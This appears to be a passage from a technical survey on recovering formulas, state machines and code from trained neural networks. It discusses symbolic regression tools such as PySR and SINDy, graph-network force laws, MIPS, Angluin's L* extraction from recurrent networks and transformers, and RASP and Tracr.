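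Because the score depends on ratios, a fall in error from 0.002 to 0.001 counts as much as a fall from 2 to 1. This works well when an exact law exists, since the error drops sharply once the search finds it. When the error declines gradually, small differences in error determine the top-scoring formula, and examining the whole Pareto front is more sensible.

### Decomposition and fixed libraries

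AI Feynman, a program by the physicists Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, keeps the brute-force search over operators, integers and variables but shortens it by breaking up the problem first. It looks for symmetries, so if a force depends on two positions only through their difference, one variable can replace two. It also checks physical units, which rules out formulas that add a mass to a length. But Cranmer's comparison of tools lists AI Feynman as unable to fit real constants. AI Feynman's benchmark supplies physical constants along with the data, whereas the scientists who discovered the laws had to find the constants too. The constants inside a network can't be supplied this way because they come from training and have no names.

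SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, fits constants but fixes the possible terms in advance. Its user writes down a library of functions $\phi_k$, and the method looks for a weighted sum that describes how a system changes:

$$\dot{x} = \sum_k c_k\,\phi_k(x)$$

Most of the weights $c_k$ should come out as zero. The Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, suits this method well:

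$$\dot{x} = \sigma(y-x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(\rho-z)-y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy-\beta z$$

A library with a constant, the three variables and all their pairwise products has ten terms, so the three equations have 30 possible weights, of which seven are nonzero. Finding them is quick because the weights enter linearly. A formula such as $e^{-1.98t}$ would have to be in the library already, because the 1.98 sits inside the exponential. PySR needs only the exponential as an operator and can fit the rest.

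### Why a component can be easier than the data

Suppose a measured quantity is $z = f(g(x))$, where $x$ is the input and each function has $N$ candidate formulas. The data contain no values of $g$, so a search on the data has to test all $N^2$ pairs of formulas. If a network has one component for $f$ and another for $g$, running it produces the missing values. The search can then fit each component separately to its own inputs and outputs, which means testing $2N$ candidates.

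Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, illustrate this with a time series of 100 steps, each with five numbers. The quantity to explain is the square of a sum over the steps:

$$z = \left(\sum_{j=1}^{100} \big(\exp(x_{j,3}) + \cos(2x_{j,1})\big)\right)^{2}$$

If finding each of the two functions requires testing a billion candidates, searching for both jointly requires testing $10^{18}$, while searching for them separately requires testing $2\times10^9$. At a million candidates per second, the joint search would take about 32,000 years and the separate searches about 33 minutes in total.

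The reduction in formula length depends on the network splitting the calculation in the same place as the formula, which in general it doesn't have to do. One component could compute the cube of $g$ and the next could undo the cube. The network's predictions would be the same, but both components would need longer formulas. The sum in the example removes most of this freedom, because adding cubes and then taking a cube root does not give the original sum.

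### Force laws and dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues used this property in graph networks, which treat particles as nodes and pairs of particles as edges. For each pair, an MLP called the message function takes both particles' features and outputs a vector, the message. The network adds up each particle's incoming messages, and a second MLP, the node function, turns the sum into the particle's acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, with forces in place of messages.

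They give an argument for why the messages should come to match the forces. Leave masses aside, and suppose that the network predicts the net force correctly for any number of neighbours. With a single neighbour, the node function $\phi$ has to turn the message $e_k$ into the force $f_k$. With several neighbours, it has to satisfy

$$\phi\Big(\sum_k e_k\Big) = \sum_k f_k = \sum_k \phi(e_k)$$

so $\phi$ is linear. If a message has as many entries as a force, $\phi$ also has an inverse, because it must be able to produce every force. The messages are then the forces up to a linear transformation, such as a rotation. Real networks satisfy the premise only roughly. The simulations contained four or eight particles, and training did not require the predictions to hold for two.

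How closely the messages matched the true forces depended on how many entries the network could use. One network's messages had 100 entries, another's had one entry per dimension of the space, and a third's had 100 entries with a penalty on their size. On particles joined by springs in two dimensions, the three predicted accelerations almost equally well, with errors of 0.047, 0.046 and 0.045. The true forces explained only 3% of the variation in the main message entries of the unrestricted network, but practically all of it in the other two. The penalty didn't always work. For electric charges in two dimensions, the forces explained 95% of the variation in the short messages and less than 1% in the penalised ones. How well a network predicts is therefore a poor guide to whether a short formula will fit its components.

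To fit the message functions, Cranmer and colleagues used Eureqa, an older commercial program that also evolves formulas. For the springs it returned a formula that, apart from a tiny added constant and some rounding, equals

$$(0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y)\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

This is the force of a spring of natural length 1, measured along one fixed direction. Eureqa returned the product multiplied out, with the same two weights in both parts. The search did not require the weights to match, so the match is good evidence for the form. A shorter, earlier paper, *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), had already fitted force laws to message functions for gravity and springs.

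The method also produced a formula that nobody had known. Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network on a simulation with 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter, to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is. With $M_i$ for the mass of halo $i$, $d_{ij}$ for the distance between two halos and $a_1$ to $a_7$ for fitted constants, the formula they extracted is

$$\text{excess density}_i = a_1 + \frac{s_i}{a_2 + a_3 M_i}, \qquad s_i = \sum_{j\neq i} \frac{M_j + a_4}{(a_6\, d_{ij})^{a_7} + a_5}$$

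The new formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. Some improvement was to be expected, since the new formula has seven fitted constants and the hand-designed one has three. But its form is also sensible, because heavy neighbours count for more and distant ones for less.

Cranmer and colleagues then repeated the procedure without the densest fifth of the halos and tested on those. The network's error rose from 0.063 on the training halos to 0.142 on the excluded ones, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. This is a welcome result for cosmology, but it means the formula describes the network wrongly on the excluded halos, where their predictions must differ by at least 0.05 on average to produce such different errors. The researchers had also refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data after extracting it, so only its form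 came from the network. The formula is therefore better evidence about dark matter than about what the network computes.

### Ten data points and a chaotic system

Tan and colleagues repeated the force experiments with PySR and added a network that starts with 100 message entries and gradually switches off those that vary least. They studied four forces, each with two message entries to explain. PySR found the right form for all eight entries in both the pruned network and the network with short messages, for six in the penalised network and for four in the unrestricted one. These counts include formulas with a small extra constant or with only one of the two displacements. PySR did not recover the forces when run on the raw data. Tan and colleagues also made the searches on the messages easier by supplying $\Delta x$, $\Delta y$ and $r$ as inputs instead of leaving PySR to build them from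 coordinates.

The formulas for forces that depend on mass omitted the receiving particle's mass, although the textbook law contains both masses. This is because the message function can compute accelerations directly. Dividing the force by the receiving particle's mass cancels that mass, and the node function then only has to pass on the sum of the messages. The formula without that mass is correct for the message function, and a search guided by the textbook law would have wrongly included it.

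A different experiment used physics-informed networks, whose training penalises violations of a known differential equation as well as errors on the data. Tan and colleagues trained three of these networks on ten data points each: one for a wave, one for a damped oscillator and one for heat spreading along a rod. They then sampled 5,000 input-output pairs from each network and ran PySR on the pairs.

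| System | True solution | Recovered formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | $\sin(3.142x)\,e^{-1.974t}$ | $\sin(3.144x)\,e^{-1.981t}$ |
| Wave | $\sin(3.142x)\cos(2.105t)$ | $\sin(3.147x)\cos(2.105t)$ |
| Oscillator | $1.005\,e^{-2t}\cos(19.90t-0.10)$ | $e^{-2.000t}\cos(19.625t)$ |

The first two formulas are excellent. In the third, PySR missed the small shift of 0.10 and partly compensated with a lower frequency, so the formula drifts out of phase with the true solution. These tests are easier than "ten data points" suggests, because each network had the differential equation built into its training and PySR's operators included the sines, cosines and exponentials that the solutions need. The experiment does show that a network can turn ten points and an equation into as many clean samples as a formula search requires.

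For the Lorenz system, Tan and colleagues simulated a single trajectory and mixed its three variables into ten with a random linear map. Their network learned a linear map from these ten to three hidden variables, and an MLP predicted how those three would change. They then used PySR to replace the MLP with three formulas built from +, − and ×. On a later stretch of the same trajectory, the network had a mean squared error of 8.2 and the formulas 15.7, both small compared with a variance of about 8,600. On 200 new trajectories with random starting points, however, the formulas had a much lower error than the network. Retraining the linear map with the formulas in place lowered their error on the original trajectory to 12.7.

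Tan and colleagues suggest that the MLP had overfitted the one trajectory it had seen. They attribute the difference between the recovered formulas and the Lorenz equations to the arbitrary hidden variables the network learned and to the MLP's imperfect fit. The hidden variables can't be the whole reason. The Lorenz equations contain no products of more than two variables, and a linear change of variables can't introduce any, yet two of the three recovered formulas contain products of three. Those terms must come from the MLP's errors or from the fitting. As in the dark matter case, the short formulas predicted the system better than the network did because they did not reproduce the network's behaviour on new inputs.

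### A quark-gluon classifier

A classifier in particle physics has no known law behind it, so a formula can only approximate it. When protons collide at high energy, quarks and gluons produce sprays of particles called jets, and physicists want to know whether a given jet came from a quark or a gluon. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn, 2026) studies ParticleNet-Lite, a graph network for this task. The network reached an AUC of 0.902 on simulated jets, where the AUC is the probability that it gives a random quark jet a higher score than a random gluon jet.

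A jet contains up to 100 particles with several features each, far too many inputs for PySR. Vent and colleagues chose seven summary quantities, trained a small network on these alone, and used that network's output as the target. It reached an AUC of 0.874. So did a PySR formula of complexity 26:

$$0.89\,\tanh^3\!\left(\frac{0.008\,C^2}{D^2(C-0.29)^2} - 0.008\,S\,R + \frac{0.56}{n}\right) + 0.061$$

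Here $n$ is the number of particles in hundreds, $S$ is the diversity of particle types, and $R$ measures how energy spreads outwards from the centre. Both $C$ and $D$ describe how the particles share the energy. The last term in the brackets is easy to interpret, since gluon jets contain more particles. The first term is odd because it becomes infinite at $C = 0.29$, where the score jumps to its maximum of 0.95 whatever the other quantities are.

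Four more runs at the same complexity gave four other formulas, all with an AUC of 0.874, and none of them behaves unusually at $C = 0.29$. The feature is therefore an accident of one run. Douven guarded against such accidents by running 50 searches on his forecasting network and counting which formulas recurred. The simplest useful formula measured how much the language models disagreed.

The equal AUCs are also weaker evidence of fidelity than they seem, because the AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks the jets. Vent and colleagues found this when they fitted formulas to a network that used only the number of particles. The formula $17.7/n$, where $n$ is now the plain count, and a much longer one had exactly the same AUC, 0.839, although the longer one's error relative to the network was about 700 times smaller. The formula using all seven quantities gave quark jets scores close to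 1 more often than the small network did. It reproduces most of that network's ranking but not its scores, and it is a further step away from ParticleNet-Lite.

The choice of operators mattered here too. Building the usual S-shaped function from elementary operations would have taken 19 nodes, so Vent and colleagues supplied tanh as an operator. They allowed only one such function because PySR tended to keep building on whichever it found first.

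### How often the search succeeds

On benchmarks with known formulas, how often a search finds the right one varies widely. Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, gave several methods 255 data points from each of the 144 known formulas in SRBench, a standard collection. They counted a formula as recovered if they could show algebraically that it differed from the true one only by an added or multiplied constant. PySR recovered slightly more than 45% of the formulas, and this rate changed little when the data came from a different range of inputs.

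The other methods were transformers that had been pretrained on large numbers of random formulas and could propose an answer without a long search. The best of the plain transformers recovered 31% of the formulas when the inputs lay in its training range, and fewer outside it. Another transformer, E2E, made accurate predictions but recovered almost no formulas, a failure that prediction error alone would not reveal. For the force $qE$ (charge times field), with inputs from outside its training range, it returned $1.02qE + 0.014q - 0.039E$.

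The highest recent rates come from easier collections. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *DIGEST*, combine evolutionary search with part of a small language model, which they keep training on the best formulas found so far. Their method recovered 93.33% of the 12 Nguyen formulas and 74.00% of the 22 Livermore formulas, averaged over 25 runs each. The best method without a language model was 0.08 and 2.59 percentage points behind. The best rival with a language model recovered about 30% and 19%, but with a different search budget. Cranmer points out that the Nguyen formulas, such as $\sin(x) + \sin(y^2)$, contain only whole-number constants. High rates on them show that a method can find a formula's form, but are little evidence that it can find the constants that make networks difficult.

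Noise makes even simple laws hard to recover. Cranmer tested six programs on nine historical laws, some with the original measurements, and allowed each program an hour per attempt. One was Hubble's law, which says that a galaxy's speed is proportional to its distance, with data from Hubble's 1929 paper. Cranmer's own program, PySR, found this law in all five attempts, another program found it once, and the other four never did. PySR recovered seven of the nine laws every time but never found Planck's law of radiation or the Rydberg formula for spectral lines. Cranmer acknowledges that he judged the results by eye and knew best how to run his own program. The pre-trained transformers that Voigt and colleagues tested also recovered formulas less often when the data were noisy or the inputs shifted.

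Fitting a formula to a network is more convenient than fitting one to telescope data, because a network's outputs contain no measurement noise and it can produce as many as the search needs. If the network has learned a law only approximately, its deviations from that law look like noise but are part of what it computes. A formula that includes them may be too long to find, and leaving them out may be better science anyway.

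The number of inputs is the harder limit. In the earlier count of expressions, doubling the number of possible leaves multiplies the number of expressions with ten operators by $2^{11}$, or 2,048. More inputs also require longer formulas, because each additional quantity added at least five nodes in Vent and colleagues' work. PySR can select the most useful inputs before it starts, but Cranmer still marks it as unsuited to high-dimensional data in his own comparison.

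Compressing the inputs first, as Tan and colleagues did with language-model layers, helps only if the component computes something that a short formula can express. They warn that a network without a suitable structure may spread one function over several components, so a formula for one component would describe only part of the function. They cite transformers trained on planetary orbits, which predicted the orbits well but implied a different force law for each sample.

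## From recurrent networks to state machines and code

The formulas that describe a network working on bits or whole numbers may need no fitted constants. If the network's hidden state takes only a limited number of values, the network is a finite state machine, a system with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them on each input. A finite table can hold the whole rule, so the search only has to find Boolean or whole-number formulas that match it.

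Michaud and colleagues built their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), on this assumption. It was one of the first methods to turn trained networks into Python code without a person inspecting the network. MIPS trains the smallest recurrent network it can, simplifies its weights, clusters its hidden states, reads the clusters as bits or integers, and fits formulas to the resulting tables.

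### Training a small network

MIPS describes a network by five integers: the length of the hidden state (up to 128 numbers), and the width and depth of both the state-update function and the output function (each up to 256 units wide and three layers deep). This gives 128 × 256 × 3 × 256 × 3 = 75,497,472 architectures. MIPS ranks them from simplest to most complex, prioritizing a shallow output function, then a shallow update function, then a short hidden state, and finally small widths.

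There are too many of these architectures to train them all, so MIPS moves up the ranking in growing steps, multiplying the rank by about 1.19 each time. At each step it trains five networks with different random starting weights. Once one of them gets all 65,536 sequences in a test batch right, MIPS does a binary search of the interval below for a lower rank that also works. This finds a small network but not always the smallest, because binary search assumes that every architecture ranked above a successful one also succeeds. That assumption can fail because an architecture with a two-number hidden state and very narrow layers ranks above one with a one-number hidden state and wide layers.

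The ranking also affects the network's internal structure. For the XOR task from the first section, MIPS chose a hidden state of one number and an update function 229 units wide. For the parity of the last three bits, it chose two hidden numbers and an update function only five units wide. The choice is easier to interpret for tasks that output the number from $k$ steps earlier, where the networks used $k+1$ hidden numbers, one for each input they had to store.

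### Simplifying the weights

Many different sets of weights give exactly the same behaviour. Suppose the update is linear apart from a constant, $h_i = Wh_{i-1} + Vx_i + b$, and the output function begins by multiplying $h_i$ by a matrix $U$. For any invertible matrix $A$, the replacements

$$W \to AWA^{-1}, \qquad V \to AV, \qquad b \to Ab, \qquad U \to UA^{-1}$$

turn every hidden state $h$ into $Ah$ and leave all outputs unchanged. Training ends up at an arbitrary member of this family, so the weights look random even when the computation is simple. MIPS looks for a simple member in five steps. If the update is nonlinear, it calculates $W$ as if the nonlinear parts were absent.

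The first step, whitening, rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, which makes the next calculation more stable. MIPS then puts $W$ into Jordan normal form, which is as close to diagonal as a change of coordinates can make it, so that each hidden number affects few others. A fully diagonal matrix is sometimes impossible. To remember the previous input, a network has to move a value from one slot to another, and the matrix that does this can't be made diagonal:

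$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A trained network will have a small number $\delta$ in place of the lower left zero. Diagonalising that matrix gives the entries $\pm\sqrt{\delta}$. If $\delta$ is 0.0001, the simplified program would multiply two variables by 0.01 and −0.01, and it would no longer be recognisable as a memory. MIPS therefore treats such small deviations as zero when it chooses the coordinates.

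Next, a Toeplitz transformation (multiplication by matrices that are constant along each diagonal) simplifies how the input enters without changing $W$. De-biasing removes constants that don't affect later steps and adjusts the output function to compensate. Finally, MIPS rounds every weight within 0.01 of an integer. The first three steps only change coordinates, but rounding alters the network, so the recovered program describes a slightly simplified version of the target.

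These steps can greatly simplify the code. For the task of summing the last five numbers, MIPS without them produced a correct program full of lines like `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With them, it produced a program in which each variable passes its value to the next and the output is `a+b+c+d+e`.

### Reading hidden states as integers

These networks usually represent integers with hidden states that form a lattice, a regular grid that may be stretched, slanted and shifted. Each hidden state has the form $h = Ak + b$, where $k$ is a list of integers, $A$ holds the steps of the grid and $b$ is an offset. Michaud and colleagues recover $k$ with a procedure they call an integer autoencoder.

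Suppose the hidden state is a single number and the clusters lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The distances between pairs of clusters are 1.5, 3.0, 4.5 and 6.0. The largest number that divides them all is 1.5, so that is the step. The offset is then 0.2:

$$1.7 = 1.5\times1+0.2, \quad 3.2 = 1.5\times2+0.2, \quad 6.2 = 1.5\times4+0.2, \quad 7.7 = 1.5\times5+0.2$$

The clusters stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. No cluster stands for 3 because 3 did not occur in the data.

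Euclid's algorithm, which finds the common divisor by repeatedly taking remainders, is sensitive to noise. From the distances 4.5 and 3.0, it gets 1.5 at once. From 4.52 and 2.99, it gets remainders of 1.53, 1.46, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.01, and returns a useless step of 0.01. If anything below 0.1 counts as zero, it returns 1.46. MIPS tries many such thresholds and keeps the lattice with the shortest description, based on both the size of the integers and the remaining error. For longer hidden states, MIPS applies the same idea to the areas or volumes of the grid's cells. If the update is linear, it can read the steps directly from the weights.

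The position of zero on the grid is arbitrary, since 1.7 could just as well stand for 0. This explains some odd constants in the recovered code. The program for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each input, and outputs 884 minus the result.

### Reading hidden states as bits

Bits are harder to read. A network that stores $b$ bits has $2^b$ clusters, which sometimes form a parallelogram but in other cases have no visible order. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a neat layout is less useful for bits because the operations that follow are nonlinear anyway. Without a layout to go by, MIPS tries every way of assigning bit strings to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are $(2^b)!$ assignments:

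| Bits | Clusters | Assignments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 |
| 4 | 16 | about $2\times10^{13}$ |

At a million assignments per second, trying every assignment for four bits would take about eight months. Many assignments differ only in the order of the bits or in which value counts as 1. Skipping these duplicates would cut the number for four bits by a factor of 384, to about 54 billion, but would still leave about $7\times10^{31}$ for five bits. MIPS solved the parity of the last two bits and of the last three but not of the last four, which requires 16 states. This is consistent with the limit.

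### From tables to code

Once every cluster has a label, two lookup tables describe the network. One gives the next state for each state and input, and the other gives the output for each state. For a Boolean table, MIPS writes one clause for each row whose output is 1 and joins the clauses with "or". The resulting formula is always correct but can be long. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, MIPS also writes a formula based on how many of them are 1, and keeps the shorter of the two. For an integer table, it tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients. If that fails, it uses the brute-force solver from AI Feynman, limited to six symbols.

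The program for adding two binary numbers, `s` and `t`, is the best-known result. It repeats these lines for each position, lowest bit first, after setting both variables to 0:

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `c = s[i]; d = t[i]` | Read the next bit of each number |
| `next_a = b ^ c ^ d` | Set the sum bit to 1 if one or three of these bits are 1 |
| `next_b = b+c+d>1` | Carry a 1 if at least two of them are 1 |
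| `a = next_a; b = next_b` | Update both variables together |
| `y = a` | Output the sum bit |

To add 3 and 6, the program receives 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 0:

| Position | Carry in | Bits | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9. Engineers call this method a ripple-carry adder. Neither update uses the old value of `a`. The variable exists only because a recurrent network can output only what its hidden state contains. The two variables correspond to the four clusters that Michaud and colleagues saw in the hidden states. They proved this program correct in Dafny. The program drops the carry after the tenth bit, so 1023 + 1 gives 0, as in ordinary ten-bit arithmetic.

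The needlessly long program for AND has a similar explanation. Its two variables allow four states, although AND needs only two. One state stands for an unequal pair of bits at the start or just after 0, 0, and another for an unequal pair at any other time, but both give the same outputs from then on. The network probably kept a faint trace of the previous step. MIPS groups hidden states by position rather than behaviour, so it did not merge the two states, and the code had to distinguish them unnecessarily.

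### What MIPS solved

MIPS found a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, the language model that Michaud and colleagues used for comparison, solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved 19. In the journal version of their paper, Michaud and colleagues list the kind of formula each task needs:

| Kind of formula | Tasks | Solved by MIPS |
|---|---|---|
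| Linear | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean | 15 | 10 |
| Other integer formula | 27 | 5 |
| Beyond the method | 2 | 0 |

Most of the tasks MIPS solved were linear, and 14 of the 32 programs only add up or repeat recent inputs. MIPS mostly failed when it had to rely on the brute-force solver. It failed on base-3 addition, for example. The network was tiny and had no measurable error, but the natural formula for each digit, $(b+c+d) \bmod 3$, takes seven symbols, and the solver tries at most six.

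Michaud and colleagues kept only tasks that their networks had learned perfectly, so the success rate of 32 out of 62 measures how often MIPS extracts an algorithm a network has learned, not how often training a network and then applying MIPS solves a new problem.

The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo dates from January 2024, so it is weak evidence about current language models. It was also uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts per task and saw two lists of ten numbers, whereas each network trained on at least 40 million sequences. Luck played some part too, since GPT-4 Turbo solved addition in base 6 but not in base 2, 3, 4, 5 or 7. Michaud and colleagues only wanted to know whether MIPS could solve tasks that a language model could not, and it did solve some that GPT-4 Turbo failed.

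They describe two main ways MIPS fails. Sometimes the hidden states nearly form a lattice, but noise puts a few of them on the wrong integer. This happened with the task $|\text{current}| - |\text{previous}|$. A person could still guess the formula from the table, but MIPS requires a formula that matches every row, and the correct one doesn't match the rows with errors. Training on a smaller range of numbers might help. In other cases the network stores information as a continuous quantity, so there are no clusters to find. MIPS failed for this reason on tasks that require finding the most frequent number so far. *Weights to Code* (2026) avoids the problem by extracting programs from a transformer designed to be discrete.

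### Learning a machine by asking questions

An older approach needs no geometry to label the states. In 1987 Dana Angluin published $L^*$, an algorithm that learns a finite state machine from the answers to two kinds of questions. A membership query asks whether the target accepts a given sequence. An equivalence query asks whether a complete candidate machine matches the target. If it doesn't, the answer must include a counterexample, a sequence that only one of the two accepts.

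We can run $L^*$ on the XOR network by saying that the network accepts a sequence if its last output is 1. $L^*$ starts with the empty sequence, which the network rejects. It then tests 0, which the network rejects, and 1, which the network accepts. This gives two states, "reject" and "accept". Further queries show that the network accepts 10 and rejects 11, so from "accept" a 0 seems to change nothing and a 1 leads back to "reject". The first proposed machine therefore accepts any sequence with an odd number of ones.

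This is wrong, but it agrees with the network on every sequence of up to two bits. The sequence 100 is a counterexample, because it contains a single 1 but ends in two equal bits. The proposed machine treats 1 and 10 as the same state, yet they behave differently when another 0 follows. $L^*$ therefore adds a column to its table for what happens after an extra 0:

| Sequence | On its own | Followed by 0 |
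|---|---|---|
| empty | reject | reject |
| 1 | accept | accept |
| 10 | accept | reject |
| 11 | reject | accept |

Each distinct row is a state. Adding another bit to any of these sequences leads to one of the same four rows, so the table is complete, and the resulting machine is correct. The process takes 14 membership queries and one counterexample. These are the same four states that MIPS finds as clusters, but $L^*$ identifies them by the outputs that follow.

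If every answer is right, $L^*$ always finds the smallest correct machine, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the algorithm. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the neural network, but equivalence queries are difficult because there are infinitely many sequences to compare.

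Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found a practical substitute. They divide the space of hidden states into regions and build a second, rougher machine with one state per region. They then explore this machine and the one proposed by $L^*$ side by side. If a single region corresponds to two different $L^*$ states, the machines must disagree on some sequence, and running the network on that sequence shows which is wrong. The sequence is a counterexample if the $L^*$ machine is wrong; if the rough machine is wrong, a classifier splits the region in two and the comparison starts again.

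This method requires a finite alphabet, a network that gives yes-or-no answers, access to its hidden states, and one accepted and one rejected sequence. Every counterexample it returns is genuine, but when the two machines agree, they may both be wrong about the network.

### Small machines and hidden mistakes

Weiss and colleagues first tried the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple rules for strings of bits, and recovered the correct machine for each in under two seconds. They then trained 54 networks on random machines with five or ten states. With 30 seconds per network, they recovered the exact machine in 36 cases, and most of the other extracted machines were highly accurate. In one case the extraction stopped too early, at two states. An earlier method by Omlin and Giles divides the range of each hidden value into equal intervals. On the ten-state tasks, it often produced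 more than 60,000 states and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

Some of the most useful results came from networks that had learned the wrong thing. One network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the extraction found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such mistake in 400 seconds. MIPS could miss similar mistakes, because it accepts a network as correct based on random tests.

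The same networks show the main weakness of $L^*$, which is that it cannot treat an answer as a mistake and so adds states to account for every irregularity. For the email network, it reached 134 states before running out of time, and that machine was barely better than chance on the training data. *CEDAR* (2026) addresses the related problem of learning a machine from a language model that sometimes gives inconsistent answers. It uses a version of the algorithm that reconciles them.

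Requiring a small number of states is also stricter than requiring a short program. To output the sum of the last five numbers, a state machine has to store the previous four. If each can take 100 values, it needs at least 100 million states, while MIPS can express the same sum with five variables and addition.

Whether a network contains a small state machine depends on its training. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on all sequences of up to ten bits to report whether the number of ones was odd. They extracted a state machine at each stage of training. At first the machine was a tree with a separate state for every training sequence, in effect a lookup table. Once the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and when few enough remained, the network suddenly gave correct answers for sequences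 of every length tested, up to 10,000 bits.

They explain the merging by continuity. If two sequences require the same future outputs and the network already gives the right answer for one, moving the other's hidden state towards the first's reduces the error. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every future output. Merging requires enough data and small initial weights, and states for short sequences may stay separate even when the others merge. An extracted machine can therefore contain redundant states, as the AND program does, even if the network has learned the task perfectly.

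In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) encourage this behaviour during training by penalising large weights in the update function, so that hidden states settle into clusters. They then convert the clusters into machines that output text, such as the plural of a noun. For nine languages, these machines scored within five percentage points of machines that linguistics students had written by hand, which took about 40 hours each. For Ingrian, they scored only 44%, against 93% for the handwritten machine. The researchers aimed to build accurate machines, so the scores measure correctness on the task, not how closely the machines match the networks.

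Other researchers have relaxed the requirements on inputs and outputs. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) handles very large or infinite alphabets by learning from recorded runs instead of queries. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes networks trained to act in partially observed surroundings and extracts state machines that choose actions.

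### Queries to transformers

Adriaensen and Maene (2024) showed in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* that the method of Weiss and colleagues can work on transformers, even though a transformer carries no hidden state from one step to the next. They replaced the hidden state with the vector from which the transformer computes its final output. They also allowed each state of the extracted machine to have any of several labels instead of just "accept" or "reject".

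They trained one-layer transformers on seven small languages, with sequences of 32 symbols, and tested them on sequences of 100. Where a transformer had learned its language, they recovered the correct machine. Transformers trained only on accepted sequences, each made up entirely of ones, failed completely on a test that included other sequences. The machines extracted from these transformers matched all their test predictions but lacked the intended machine's state for rejected sequences, which explains the failure.

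The results for parity are less reassuring. The transformers' predictions were no better than chance near the end of the long sequences, yet two of the three extractions returned the correct parity machine, both in under a quarter of a second. On average over the three runs, the extracted machines matched only about half of those late predictions. The equivalence check had evidently compared too few long sequences to detect the transformers' failures on them.

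da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, replace this check with random sampling, so they need only the network's yes-or-no answers. For the $i$-th equivalence query, they draw

$$n(i) = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

samples. The chance of ever accepting a machine that is wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the samples' distribution is then at most $\delta$. If both are 0.05, the first query takes 74 samples. The guarantee is only as good as the distribution, and rare mistakes can still go unnoticed, as in the email example.

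They also go beyond finite state machines to grammars, which need only a few rules to cover nested structures, such as balanced parentheses, at every depth. No finite state machine can recognise these structures at every depth, because it would have to count without limit. When Weiss and colleagues tried to extract one, each new machine handled one more level of nesting than the last.

Earlier work on such grammars assumed, without checking, that the network rejects every sequence with unmatched parentheses. Da Silva and Yovine tested this on a transformer trained to recognise balanced parentheses. On properly matched sequences, they recovered exactly the right grammar, which has two rules. But the transformer also accepted 9,535 of 12,001 queries with unmatched sequences. The queries were not a random sample, so this proportion is not an error rate, but these acceptances mean that the two-rule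 grammar describes the transformer only on balanced sequences.

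## Rewriting a trained transformer as a program

Querying a transformer recovers a rule for its answers but not the steps that lead to them. Those steps are in the weights, and writing them as code requires a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced such a language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). The three researchers had earlier extracted state machines from recurrent networks and wanted a comparable model of computation for transformers.

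### RASP

A RASP program works on whole sequences. It starts with two of them, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds new sequences of the same length with three kinds of operation:

- An elementwise operation computes each entry of the new sequence from the entries at the same position, as an MLP layer does.
- `select` compares every position with every other and produces a table of true and false values, which corresponds to an attention matrix.
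- `aggregate` averages, for each position, the values at the positions that `select` marked. This corresponds to the rest of an attention head.

To sort the numbers 30, 10, 20, the program selects the numbers smaller than each one and counts them, which gives 2, 0, 1. These counts are the positions where the numbers belong, counting from 0. A second `select` pairs each position with the number that belongs there, and `aggregate` copies the numbers across to give 10, 20, 30. A transformer needs two attention layers for this, because the second selection depends on the result of the first.

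RASP has no loops that run longer on longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. But its elementwise operations can be almost any function, so a single line of a short program can contain a complicated step.

### Compiling programs into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler represents the program as a graph of operations and lists the values each operation can produce. Each elementwise operation becomes an MLP, and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head. The compiler arranges these blocks in layers and gives each variable separate dimensions of the residual stream. For a program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", the stream has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one marks each "x" and one holds the answer.

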